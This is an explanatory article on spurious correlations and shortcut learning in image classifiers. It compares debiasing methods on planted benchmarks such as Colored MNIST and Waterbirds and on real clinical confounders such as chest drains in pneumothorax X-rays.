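# Testing debiasing methods with planted and real spurious correlations

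## What is a spurious correlation, and how does a benchmark test for it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not reliably where people will use the model. The label is what the model has to predict, and a feature is anything that varies in the input. For example, an image classifier might be trained on chest X-rays labeled by whether the patient has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). If most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, the classifier can score well by detecting tubes. It will then tend to miss patients who have not been treated yet.

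Debiasing methods, also called mitigation methods, are training or correction procedures that aim to prevent this. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are datasets with a known spurious correlation and a fixed way of scoring. Researchers plant some of these correlations themselves, while others are already in the data. A method that succeeds on a planted correlation may still fail on one that was not planted.

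### Four overlapping terms

The terminology is not standardized. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour" as names for one underlying problem, which researchers have studied separately under each name. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces.) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses several of these names in its title.

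*UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated if P(y | a) ≠ P(y) in the training data, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This inequality also holds for features that a model should use, since the visible edge of a collapsed lung changes the probability of pneumothorax too. Because the data alone can't determine which features are relevant, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the task to decide. The background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that arise only in the sampling, such as a photographer's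 signature that happens to appear on one class of pictures.

A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. *UNMASK* treats shortcuts as a subset of the correlated attributes, because a model may use only some of them. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires testing the model as well as finding a correlation in the dataset.

An artefact is a visible or measurable trace in an image that is not the disease itself, such as a ruler next to a mole, a drain, or scanner noise. Many artefacts don't correlate with anything of interest. Spurious features also include plenty that are not artefacts, such as patient sex.

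The most confusing term is "confounder", which strictly means a common cause of two variables. In the survey's bird example, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so those characteristics are the confounder, and the background only correlates with the label. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the word loosely for any feature that spuriously correlates with the label, which would make the background the confounder. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses both senses. Its causal diagram shows a confounder as the common cause of two variables, but its text calls the second of those variables the confounder. The survey recommends keeping the strict sense, but the field has not followed this advice, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

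### Why ordinary training picks up the feature

The baseline in every comparison is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model f is on one image, and ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the n training images:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum includes only images x and labels y, not the spurious attribute, so it does not distinguish real features from spurious ones that lower the average equally well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that ERM will favour the spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real signal.

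*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters that the spurious feature is easier to learn. It used small photographs of objects with visual corruptions applied, so that 99% of the training images of each object carried the corruption assigned to it. A network trained to name the object got 22.7% right on a test set without the correlation, against 80.0% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When the roles were swapped and the task was to name the corruption, the figures were 98.3% and 99.6%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it did serious harm only when the spurious feature was the easier one. Ease is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models took shortcuts that were no easier to learn, and other work in which the relevant features were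 noisier than the spurious ones.

### The two-by-two table

With one yes-or-no label and one yes-or-no feature, every image falls into one of four groups. Take 1,000 training images in two equal classes, with the feature pointing to the right label in 95% of them:

| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 475 (aligned) | 25 (conflicting) | 500 |
| No disease | 25 (conflicting) | 475 (aligned) | 500 |

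The feature predicts the right label in aligned images and the wrong one in conflicting images. A model that uses only the feature, answering "disease" whenever it is present, gets all 950 aligned images right and all 50 conflicting images wrong. Its accuracy is 95% overall, 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. On a balanced test set, with 250 images in each group, the same model scores 50%, no better than chance. On an inverted test set, where only 5% of images are aligned, it scores 5%.

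By comparison, a model that ignores the feature and recognises the disease correctly in 80% of the images of every group scores 80% on all three test sets. On data resembling the training set, the model that uses the feature scores 15 points higher, so anyone who looks only at such data will prefer it.

Real tables are rarely so symmetrical. In Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land. Landbirds are the larger class, so the 4,795 training images split into 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The paper's ERM network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst test group. It fitted even the smallest training group almost perfectly, so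 it could memorise those 56 exceptions without learning much about waterbirds from them.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has training data in which the correlation holds and test data in which it is weaker, absent or reversed. Researchers also hold back validation data from training and use them to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in both their validation and test sets. They point out that in a typical application the validation set would be a random sample of the skewed data, which would make tuning for the rare groups noisier.

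Group labels record which cell of the table each image belongs to. Researchers who planted the feature themselves already have these labels. For real features, a person has to check each image for the feature, or a second model has to predict whether it is present. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a model to label chest drains in CheXpert, a large public collection of X-rays. It trained a drain detector on a small annotated subset, ran it over the frontal images and kept only the confident predictions. Some of these group labels are presumably wrong.

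The last part is the metric, and two are common. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The model that uses only the feature has a worst-group accuracy of 0% on all three test sets above, so the metric reveals the failure even where overall accuracy is 95%. It requires enough images per group. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses balanced test sets of 100 images, which leaves 25 per group, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

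AUROC, a metric common in medical work, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The model that reads only the feature scores the positive image higher when that image has the feature and the negative one lacks it. On data like the training set, this happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The two images tie with probability 0.095, so the AUROC is 0.9025 + 0.095/2 = 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.50 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted one.

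AUROC is undefined within each of the four groups because each contains only positives or only negatives, so researchers split the images by the feature alone. The model above gives the same score to every image that has the feature, so its AUROC among those images falls to 0.50. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports such a split for pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, another public X-ray collection: 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. A small gap like this doesn't rule out that a model relies on drains, because adding the same amount to the score of every image with a drain wouldn't change the ranking within either subset.

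### How the main mitigation methods work

The simplest approach is to balance the cells of the table. Reweighting gives conflicting images more weight in the average, and resampling shows them to the model more often or drops some of the aligned ones. In the example above, counting each conflicting image 19 times would bring every cell to 475.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), from Sagawa and colleagues, computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these instead of the overall average. This has little effect if the network can memorise the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With a much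 stronger penalty on large network weights, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

Reweighting and Group DRO, in their basic forms, need a group label for every training image. Two-stage methods try to avoid this by using a model's mistakes to identify conflicting images. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second network with the images the first got wrong repeated many times. This assumes that the first network will have learned the easy feature, so that its errors are mostly on conflicting images. JTT still uses group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings. *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues) trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased by a loss that favours easy images, and the other weights each image by the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks'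 losses.

Last-layer retraining, or DFR (deep feature reweighting), starts from an observation by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their ERM network, trained on Waterbirds images with 95% alignment, scored 73.8% in the worst group, but 93.7% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like and was giving the background too much weight in its final step. DFR keeps the rest of the network as it is and retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal groups. (The 73.8% is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ERM at the same alignment, so even the baseline depends on how a team trains it.)

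Another family of methods constrains the network's internal representation of the image. In adversarial training, as Müller and Berens describe it, an extra classifier learns to predict the spurious feature from that representation, while the rest of the network learns to prevent it from doing so. Dependence-minimising methods split the representation into one part for the disease and one for the spurious feature, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two. One measure of this dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent.

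Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. It assumes that the spurious correlation varies between environments and the causal one does not. If every hospital places drains in the same kinds of patients, IRM cannot identify the correlation between drains and the label as spurious.

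Another limit of reweighting and Group DRO is that they cannot help at 100% alignment, because the table's two conflicting cells contain no images to upweight. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the same case can be easy for methods in which a person marks the offending region of the image.

### From planted to natural correlations

Benchmarks differ in how much of the correlation the researchers made themselves. They fall roughly on a scale of four steps:

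| Type | Where the feature comes from | Who set the strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully planted | Researchers add it to simple images | Researchers | Coloured digits |
| Planted in real images | Researchers add it to photographs or scans | Researchers | Waterbirds, 95% aligned |
| Amplified | Already in the images | Researchers, by choosing which images to keep | Chest drains, 75% aligned |
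| Natural | Already in the images | The data collection | Gender and hair colour in CelebA |

Waterbirds belongs on the second row because its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of lakes, oceans and forests. For the third row, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* selected X-rays so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) similarly sampled breast MRI patients so that a recorded characteristic, such as ethnicity, was correlated with the presence of a tumour in the training data but not in the test data.

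Papers often reduce this scale to "synthetic versus real", which conflates where the feature comes from with who set its strength. An amplified correlation has a real origin but an artificial strength, so papers label it inconsistently. Kirichenko and colleagues describe Waterbirds as synthetically generated, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists its correlation as one that originates in the world. Both descriptions are defensible, since waterbirds do live near water but the people who built the dataset chose the 95%. Müller and Berens likewise count patient sex in chest X-rays as a natural confounder (in the loose sense), in a study that also varies the degree of confounding.

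Researchers have less control over the data in the benchmarks lower in the table. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they could paste more waterbirds onto forest backgrounds. For CelebA they had to use the official split, in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and they could not produce more. Amplification restores some control but leaves less data. CheXpert contains 224,316 X-rays, but only 2,307 remained for training after *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* discarded the uncertain drain labels, kept one image per patient and fixed the alignment at 75%.

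## Why do so many debiasing results rest on coloured digits and other planted correlations?

Planting a correlation, unlike amplifying an existing one, does not require discarding data. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a researcher who wants colour to predict the digit can colour all 60,000 training images. The researcher also knows exactly which colour each image received. This control is much of the appeal of planted tests, and coloured digits are the simplest example of it.

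### The construction of Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced the version that later work on IRM took up. IRM needs more than one training environment, so they made two, plus a third for testing, in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label at random in 25% of the images. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
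3. Colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Shape alone can predict the final label at most 75% of the time, because a digit's shape doesn't indicate whether its label was flipped. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images, which is the average of the rates in the two equally sized training environments.

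A model can use both colour and shape. Colour alone gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, and shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1. Given the label, the two err independently, so their odds multiply to 17 to 1 when they agree. When they disagree, the odds are 5.7 divided by 3, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of colour. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates. It is 85% accurate on the training data and 10% accurate in the test environment.

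Because of the flipped labels, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and collecting more of the same data doesn't change that. Without the flips, shape would predict every training label correctly while colour still got 15% wrong, so ERM would have a reason to learn shape.

### What IRM achieved, and what later work found

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this data and averaged the results over ten runs. The last two rows are calculated from the construction:

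| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only, best possible | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy was slightly higher than predicting from colour alone would give, presumably because the network memorised some of the exceptions. IRM came within about six points of the network given no colour information.

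IRM can detect the problem because the strength of the colour correlation differs between the training environments. A model that reads colour should give its answer odds of 4 to 1 in the 80% environment and 9 to 1 in the 90% environment, so no single level of confidence is right in both. For shape, the right odds are 3 to 1 everywhere. The practical form of the method, IRMv1, turns this into a penalty. It multiplies the model's output Φ by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds the following term to the loss Rₑ of each environment e:

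λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1

The gradient ∇_w measures whether scaling the model's confidence up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. It can be zero in both environments if the model uses shape, but not if it uses colour alone. The weight λ sets how much a nonzero gradient counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

The result depended heavily on tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a 50-trial random search, which chose a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) acknowledges choosing the ranges of its settings by looking at test performance, as earlier papers had done, and says this is hard to avoid on Colored MNIST. It is hard to avoid because choosing a model by its accuracy on validation images from the training environments would favour one that relies on colour.

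Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods on the same task, including IRMv1. They chose the penalty weight and stopping point using test accuracy, which should have inflated every method's score, yet all nine failed when training started from random weights. IRMv1 reached 54.0%, against 50% for guessing, and 68.9% when the network was first trained with ERM. However, the right amount of pretraining varied between methods, and too much could reduce performance by more than 20%. In another experiment, they started networks from the correct solution, obtained by training on digits without the colour cue. All six methods reported, including IRMv1, drifted towards using colour, so the penalties were too weak to keep a good solution in place as well as hard to optimise.

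IRM also did poorly when researchers changed the test. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on coloured digits with two colours for each label and tried two ways of dividing them into environments. IRM never beat ERM, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall sharply when the spurious correlation is strong. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM gained little over ERM.

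Some of these failures occur because the penalty is only a proxy for the idea behind IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, to study the method without the complications of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues cite this work to argue that IRM's constraints can have spurious solutions. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the invariance it aims for. The 66.9% is a valid result for one task with carefully chosen settings, but weak evidence that IRM will remove a spurious correlation elsewhere.

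### One name, several tests

The name Colored MNIST is older than IRM. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) had already planted colour in the digits. They explained that the makers of ordinary benchmarks try to give training and test data the same distribution, which hides the effect Kim and colleagues wanted to measure. They gave each of the ten classes its own colour. Every training digit has its class's colour, with some random variation, and every test digit has one of the ten colours at random. More variation makes the bias weaker, because widely scattered colours identify the class less clearly.

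Nam and colleagues, who proposed Learning from Failure, also used ten digits and ten colours, but not all of their training digits have the colour of their class. Between 95% and 99.5% do, and the rest have one of the other nine colours.

| | Arjovsky and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 (0–4 and 5–9) | 10 | 10 |
| Flipped labels | 25% | None | None |
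| Colours | 2 | 10, with variation | 10, with variation |
| Alignment in training | 80% and 90% | 100% | 95% to 99.5% |
| Colours at test | Correlation reversed | Random | Balanced |

Scores reported under the same dataset name are therefore hard to compare. At 99% alignment, Nam and colleagues reported 50.3% for ERM and 74.0% for Learning from Failure. On their version, a network trained on uncorrelated colours reached 96.4%, 22 points above Learning from Failure. On the version from Arjovsky and colleagues, 74% would be one point below the best possible score for a model that ignores colour. An ERM score of 50% would also be no better than chance on that version, which has two classes, but it is five times chance on Nam and colleagues' version, which has ten.

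Even the alignment of the test images can mislead, because the same percentage means different things depending on the number of colours. The test set from Arjovsky and colleagues has two colours, so its 10% alignment means that the correlation has reversed, and a model that follows colour does much worse than chance. A balanced test set with ten colours also has 10% alignment, but there colour carries no information about the label.

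The ranking of methods can also change. On ten-colour digits, Learning from Failure beat every method that Nam and colleagues compared it with, including Group DRO, which had the group labels. But on the two-colour version, it was one of the nine methods that failed when Zhang and colleagues trained them from random weights. The flipped labels are a likely reason. Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a biased network gets wrong, and in the two-colour version many of these have a wrong label as well as an unusual colour.

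*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses another variant of Colored MNIST, in which the model has to tell even digits from odd ones, and in one setting the background is coloured instead of the digit. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds three versions that differ in how the link between colour and label arises. In one of them, the researchers create the correlation only by selecting which pairs of digit and colour to keep, so the probability of a label given a particular coloured image is the same in every environment. A reader comparing two Colored MNIST scores first has to check the classes, the noise, the alignment and the causal link in each version.

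### From digits to photographs

Waterbirds brought the same kind of test to photographs. Sagawa and colleagues built it to study models that rely on the background instead of recognising the object. They took the birds from a photograph collection, CUB, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds come from another collection, Places, and Liu and colleagues list bamboo and broadleaf forests as the land scenes. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for all three parts of the dataset:

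| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |

The validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does. This helps methods such as last-layer retraining (DFR) when they retrain the network on the validation images.

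Unlike the coloured digits from Arjovsky and colleagues, Waterbirds has no deliberately flipped labels, so even in training the bird's appearance is in principle a better guide to the label than the background. This is hard for the network to learn because few training images show a bird against a background that doesn't match its type.

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, argue that this makes Waterbirds a poor way to separate good methods from bad ones. It has two classes and one spurious feature that is easy to learn, and nearly all the methods they reviewed reach a similar worst-group accuracy on it. They also showed how much of that accuracy depends on pretraining, meaning that the network has already learned from another, larger collection of images. Their worst-group results were:

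| Method | Pretrained network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7% | 12.8% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% |

Guessing between two classes would be right 50% of the time. A high score on Waterbirds may therefore mainly reflect how well a method uses bird features the network already had. This fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found when they replaced the backgrounds with grey.

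Joshi and colleagues responded by returning to digits with SpuCoMNIST, a synthetic dataset that lets researchers control more properties at once, including how hard the spurious feature is to learn and how much noise is in the labels or features. Methods that infer the groups from a model's behaviour did poorly when the spurious feature was subtle, and even a small share of wrong labels harmed methods that optimise for the worst group. Neither problem could have appeared on Waterbirds, because its backgrounds are obvious and its labels are clean.

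Spawrious, which Lynch and colleagues released in 2023, uses generated photographs. An image generator can produce a whole scene and more examples of any rare group, while pasting requires existing pictures and can leave visible edges around the object. Joshi and colleagues still count Spawrious among the datasets that are too easy, because it also has one spurious feature that models learn easily, and existing methods already score highly on it.

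UrbanCars has two planted shortcuts instead of one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images contain several cues at once, and that a test with only one can't show whether a method just moves the model from one shortcut to another. In UrbanCars, models must tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

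The background matches the car in 95% of the training images of each class, and so does the second object. The two vary independently within a class, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only one matches in 4.75% for each cue, and neither matches in 0.25%. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the rarest combination, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. Many existing methods reduced reliance on one cue and increased it on the other. (Joshi and colleagues describe this benchmark as having only one spurious feature, which does not match its construction.)

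### The advantages of planting

Because researchers know what they added, they can remove it and measure how well a model could have done without it. In the Colored MNIST results, the greyscale network scores 73.0%, which serves as a target for IRM. Without that target, readers couldn't tell whether IRM's 66.9% was a partial failure or close to the best that the noisy labels allow. Researchers seldom have such a reference score for real data, because the data rarely includes the same patient at the same moment without the drain.

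Researchers can also vary the strength of the correlation and keep everything else the same. Nam and colleagues did this with ten-colour digits, scoring each network on balanced data:

| Aligned training images | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

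The advantage of Learning from Failure over ERM grows from 8 points in the first row to 28 in the last, so how useful the method looks depends on which correlation strengths a paper reports.

Planting a feature also lets researchers test cause and effect directly, because they can show a model the same image with and without the feature. This works even for a shortcut that was already in the data. Li and colleagues noticed that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to every validation image and tested existing networks. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points. That rise is hard to explain unless the network treats the watermark as evidence of a carton. The overall drop is weaker evidence,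 because the watermark might only have covered something important.

Planting a feature gives exact group labels without any annotation. Getting similar labels for real photographs takes much more work, as it did for BAR, a dataset of human actions that Nam and colleagues built because they considered existing benchmarks unrealistic. In BAR the spurious feature is the place. For example, nearly all training pictures of climbing show a rock wall. The images came without place labels, so crowd workers answered up to three yes-or-no questions about each one and drew a box around the clue to the place. The dataset has 2,595 images, and the smallest class in the evaluation set, fishing, has 42. ERM's accuracy on climbing was 59%, with a spread of about 17 points over three runs, whereas its spread on the coloured digits stayed below 2 points. With so much noise on BAR, only large differences between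 methods are detectable.

Finally, planted tests take little compute, especially on digits. The IRM network has three layers and trains for 501 steps. With tests this small, Zhang and colleagues could combine nine methods with six lengths of pretraining and five penalty weights, up to 270 settings before any repeats. Few groups could do the same with large networks and medical scans, and without such a sweep the sensitivity to pretraining might have gone unnoticed.

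### Why the same tests stay in use

Researchers start with planted data because of these advantages, but they also keep using particular datasets so that they can compare new methods with those in earlier papers. This comparison requires the same images, split in the same way. Liu and colleagues reused the training, validation and test split of Waterbirds unchanged. Li and colleagues set both correlations in UrbanCars to 95%, explicitly following the figure chosen for Waterbirds. These papers give no evidence that 95% is typical of spurious correlations outside benchmarks.

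Waterbirds was still in use in 2025. *AIM* (2025), which proposes a method based on masking parts of the image, tests it on the 95% version and on a harder one in which every training bird has the matching background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) presents Waterbirds as its "real data application", although the same passage calls the dataset semi-synthetic. Some recent work uses features that nobody planted, such as the chest drains in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). These few examples can't establish which practice is more common, but they show that new methods are still tested on planted data and that authors sometimes present it as real.

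### Assumptions built into planted tests

These benchmarks are useful because researchers control the correlation, but that control also limits the kind of problem they represent. Most have one spurious feature, and the researchers know what it is. Kim and colleagues state this knowledge as a condition of their method, which needs labels or statistics for the bias. Methods that infer the groups don't need such labels, but they still benefit from a test in which only one shortcut is worth finding. UrbanCars adds a second known shortcut but doesn't cover the case in which nobody has noticed the feature.

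The planted feature is also present in every image. Each digit has a colour and each bird has a background, and in the standard versions that colour or background points to either the right label or the wrong one. Bias prevalence, the share of images that carry a strongly biased feature value, is therefore 100% by construction, and a model has no neutral images from which to learn the real task without the planted feature's influence.

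Most planted features are easy to learn, and Learning from Failure and JTT depend on this to find the images that conflict with the planted correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe such methods as looking for the second-easiest feature, which is the right one in Colored MNIST because its makers designed the dataset to defeat ERM. They tested the assumption on a reversed version, in which shape predicts the label better than colour does, and all the methods of this kind failed. ERM would have the least trouble with such data, so a method that assumes a shortcut can do harm when the data has none worth correcting.

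Lastly, researchers can separate a planted feature from the object. Converting a coloured digit to greyscale leaves its shape intact, and the outline used to cut out a bird also marks where the background begins. This favours methods that split a network's internal representation into a part for the label and a part for the spurious feature, since the images were made from two separate parts. The separation is harder in some planted tests, such as those based on Morpho-MNIST, where researchers alter the strokes of the digit itself, so removing the spurious feature means changing the pixels that identify the digit.

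## What do real confounders in clinical images look like?

Researchers choose which images get a planted feature, but a real one appears in a clinical image because someone treated the patient, chose a scanner or became suspicious of a mole. Medical papers tend to loosely call all of these features confounders. They correlate with disease for different reasons, which affect whether the correlation will hold in another hospital and whether a debiasing method should remove the feature.

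### Chest drains

A chest drain is a consequence of treating the disease:

> pneumothorax → doctor inserts a drain → drain visible in the X-ray

Drains are probably the clinical feature that most resembles a planted one, because in Colored MNIST the label also determines the feature. But a doctor's decision to insert a drain depends on more than the diagnosis, and doctors also use drains for other conditions, such as fluid around the lungs.

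In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the false positives and false negatives of an existing network trained on the NIH-CXR14 X-rays. Many of the pneumothoraces the network had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the subset with drains and 60% of the time in the subset without.

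The overall figure hid this because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. The other 20% matter more clinically, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. (The figures don't quite fit together. If the network ranked both kinds of case against the same negative images, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. Either the negatives differed or the 80% is too high.)

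These gaps are much larger than the one reported for the same collection in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*. That paper used a different network and split both the pneumothorax cases and the negatives by drain, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split only the pneumothorax cases. When only those cases are split, a network that detects drains can more easily separate pneumothorax cases with a drain from the negatives, because most negatives don't have one.

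Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with new networks. They trained on between 4,000 and 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, half of them with pneumothorax, and tested on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. Each test used 300 positive images and 300 drain-free negative ones, and only the share of positives with a drain changed. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, also trained a network on the NIH images and compared both kinds of case with the same healthy patients. The results agree in direction:

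| Study | Test images | AUROC, cases with drain | AUROC, cases without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Murali and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 24,000 training images | CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 24,000 training images | NIH-CXR14 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

More training data raised the scores but narrowed the gap only slightly. On CheXpert, the gap was about 10 points with 4,000 training images and 8 points with 24,000.

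Large pretrained networks show the same pattern. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025, not the group that built UrbanCars) tested eight foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large image collections for reuse in many tasks. Six had medical images in their pretraining data. The relevant test used only the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces in a set of 4,758 X-rays.

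They first kept each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a network detects, ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 for patients with a chest tube and from 0.44 to 0.58 for those without one. Retraining the whole network raised the highest sensitivity without a tube to 0.72, but six of the eight networks stayed at 0.50 or below.

Li and colleagues probably overstate the result when they describe the fixed networks as no better than random guessing on patients without tubes. A sensitivity of 0.5 matches guessing only if the network also flags half of the healthy images. The same numbers are labeled AUROC in one table, for which 0.5 would be chance, but sensitivity in the text and charts. The estimates are also rough, because the set has only 138 small pneumothoraces without a tube, or about 28 in each of the five test rounds. Even so, the difference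 between patients with and without tubes is too large and too consistent across networks to be noise.

### Are the cases with drains just easier?

A gap between cases with and without drains doesn't prove that the network uses the drain. Doctors may insert drains in patients whose pneumothorax is larger and therefore easier to see:

> size of the collapse → doctor inserts a drain
>
> size of the collapse → pneumothorax easier to see in the X-ray

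If so, a network that ignored drains completely would also do better on the cases that have them.

Pneumothorax size does not seem to be the explanation in the data used by Li and colleagues. The share of patients with a tube was slightly lower in the largest quarter of pneumothoraces (71%) than in the smallest (77%). This may be because a tube lets the lung expand again, so an X-ray taken after treatment shows a smaller collapse than the original.

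Li and colleagues also trained the networks to outline the collapsed area, and scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap with the true outline and 1 for a perfect match. All nine networks, eight fine-tuned and one trained from scratch, outlined small pneumothoraces with tubes slightly worse than those without. They should have done better if the cases with tubes were easier to see. The network trained from scratch had the best score without a tube, 0.31, and scored 0.25 with one. Yet the same networks were far better at classifying the cases with tubes, as one would expect if they recognised the tube and not the collapse.

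In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) also found that their networks gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with drains. In CheXpert, this was also true of images labelled as free of pneumothorax. The size of the collapse should not explain the result in those images, because they should show no collapse, although some of the labels may be wrong.

Murali and colleagues measured the layer at which a network's answer settles by applying a simple classifier to each layer's output. The answer settled after 53 layers on average when every pneumothorax case had a drain, and after 75 when none did. This is consistent with drains being an easy cue, but equally consistent with the treated cases being easier for some other reason.

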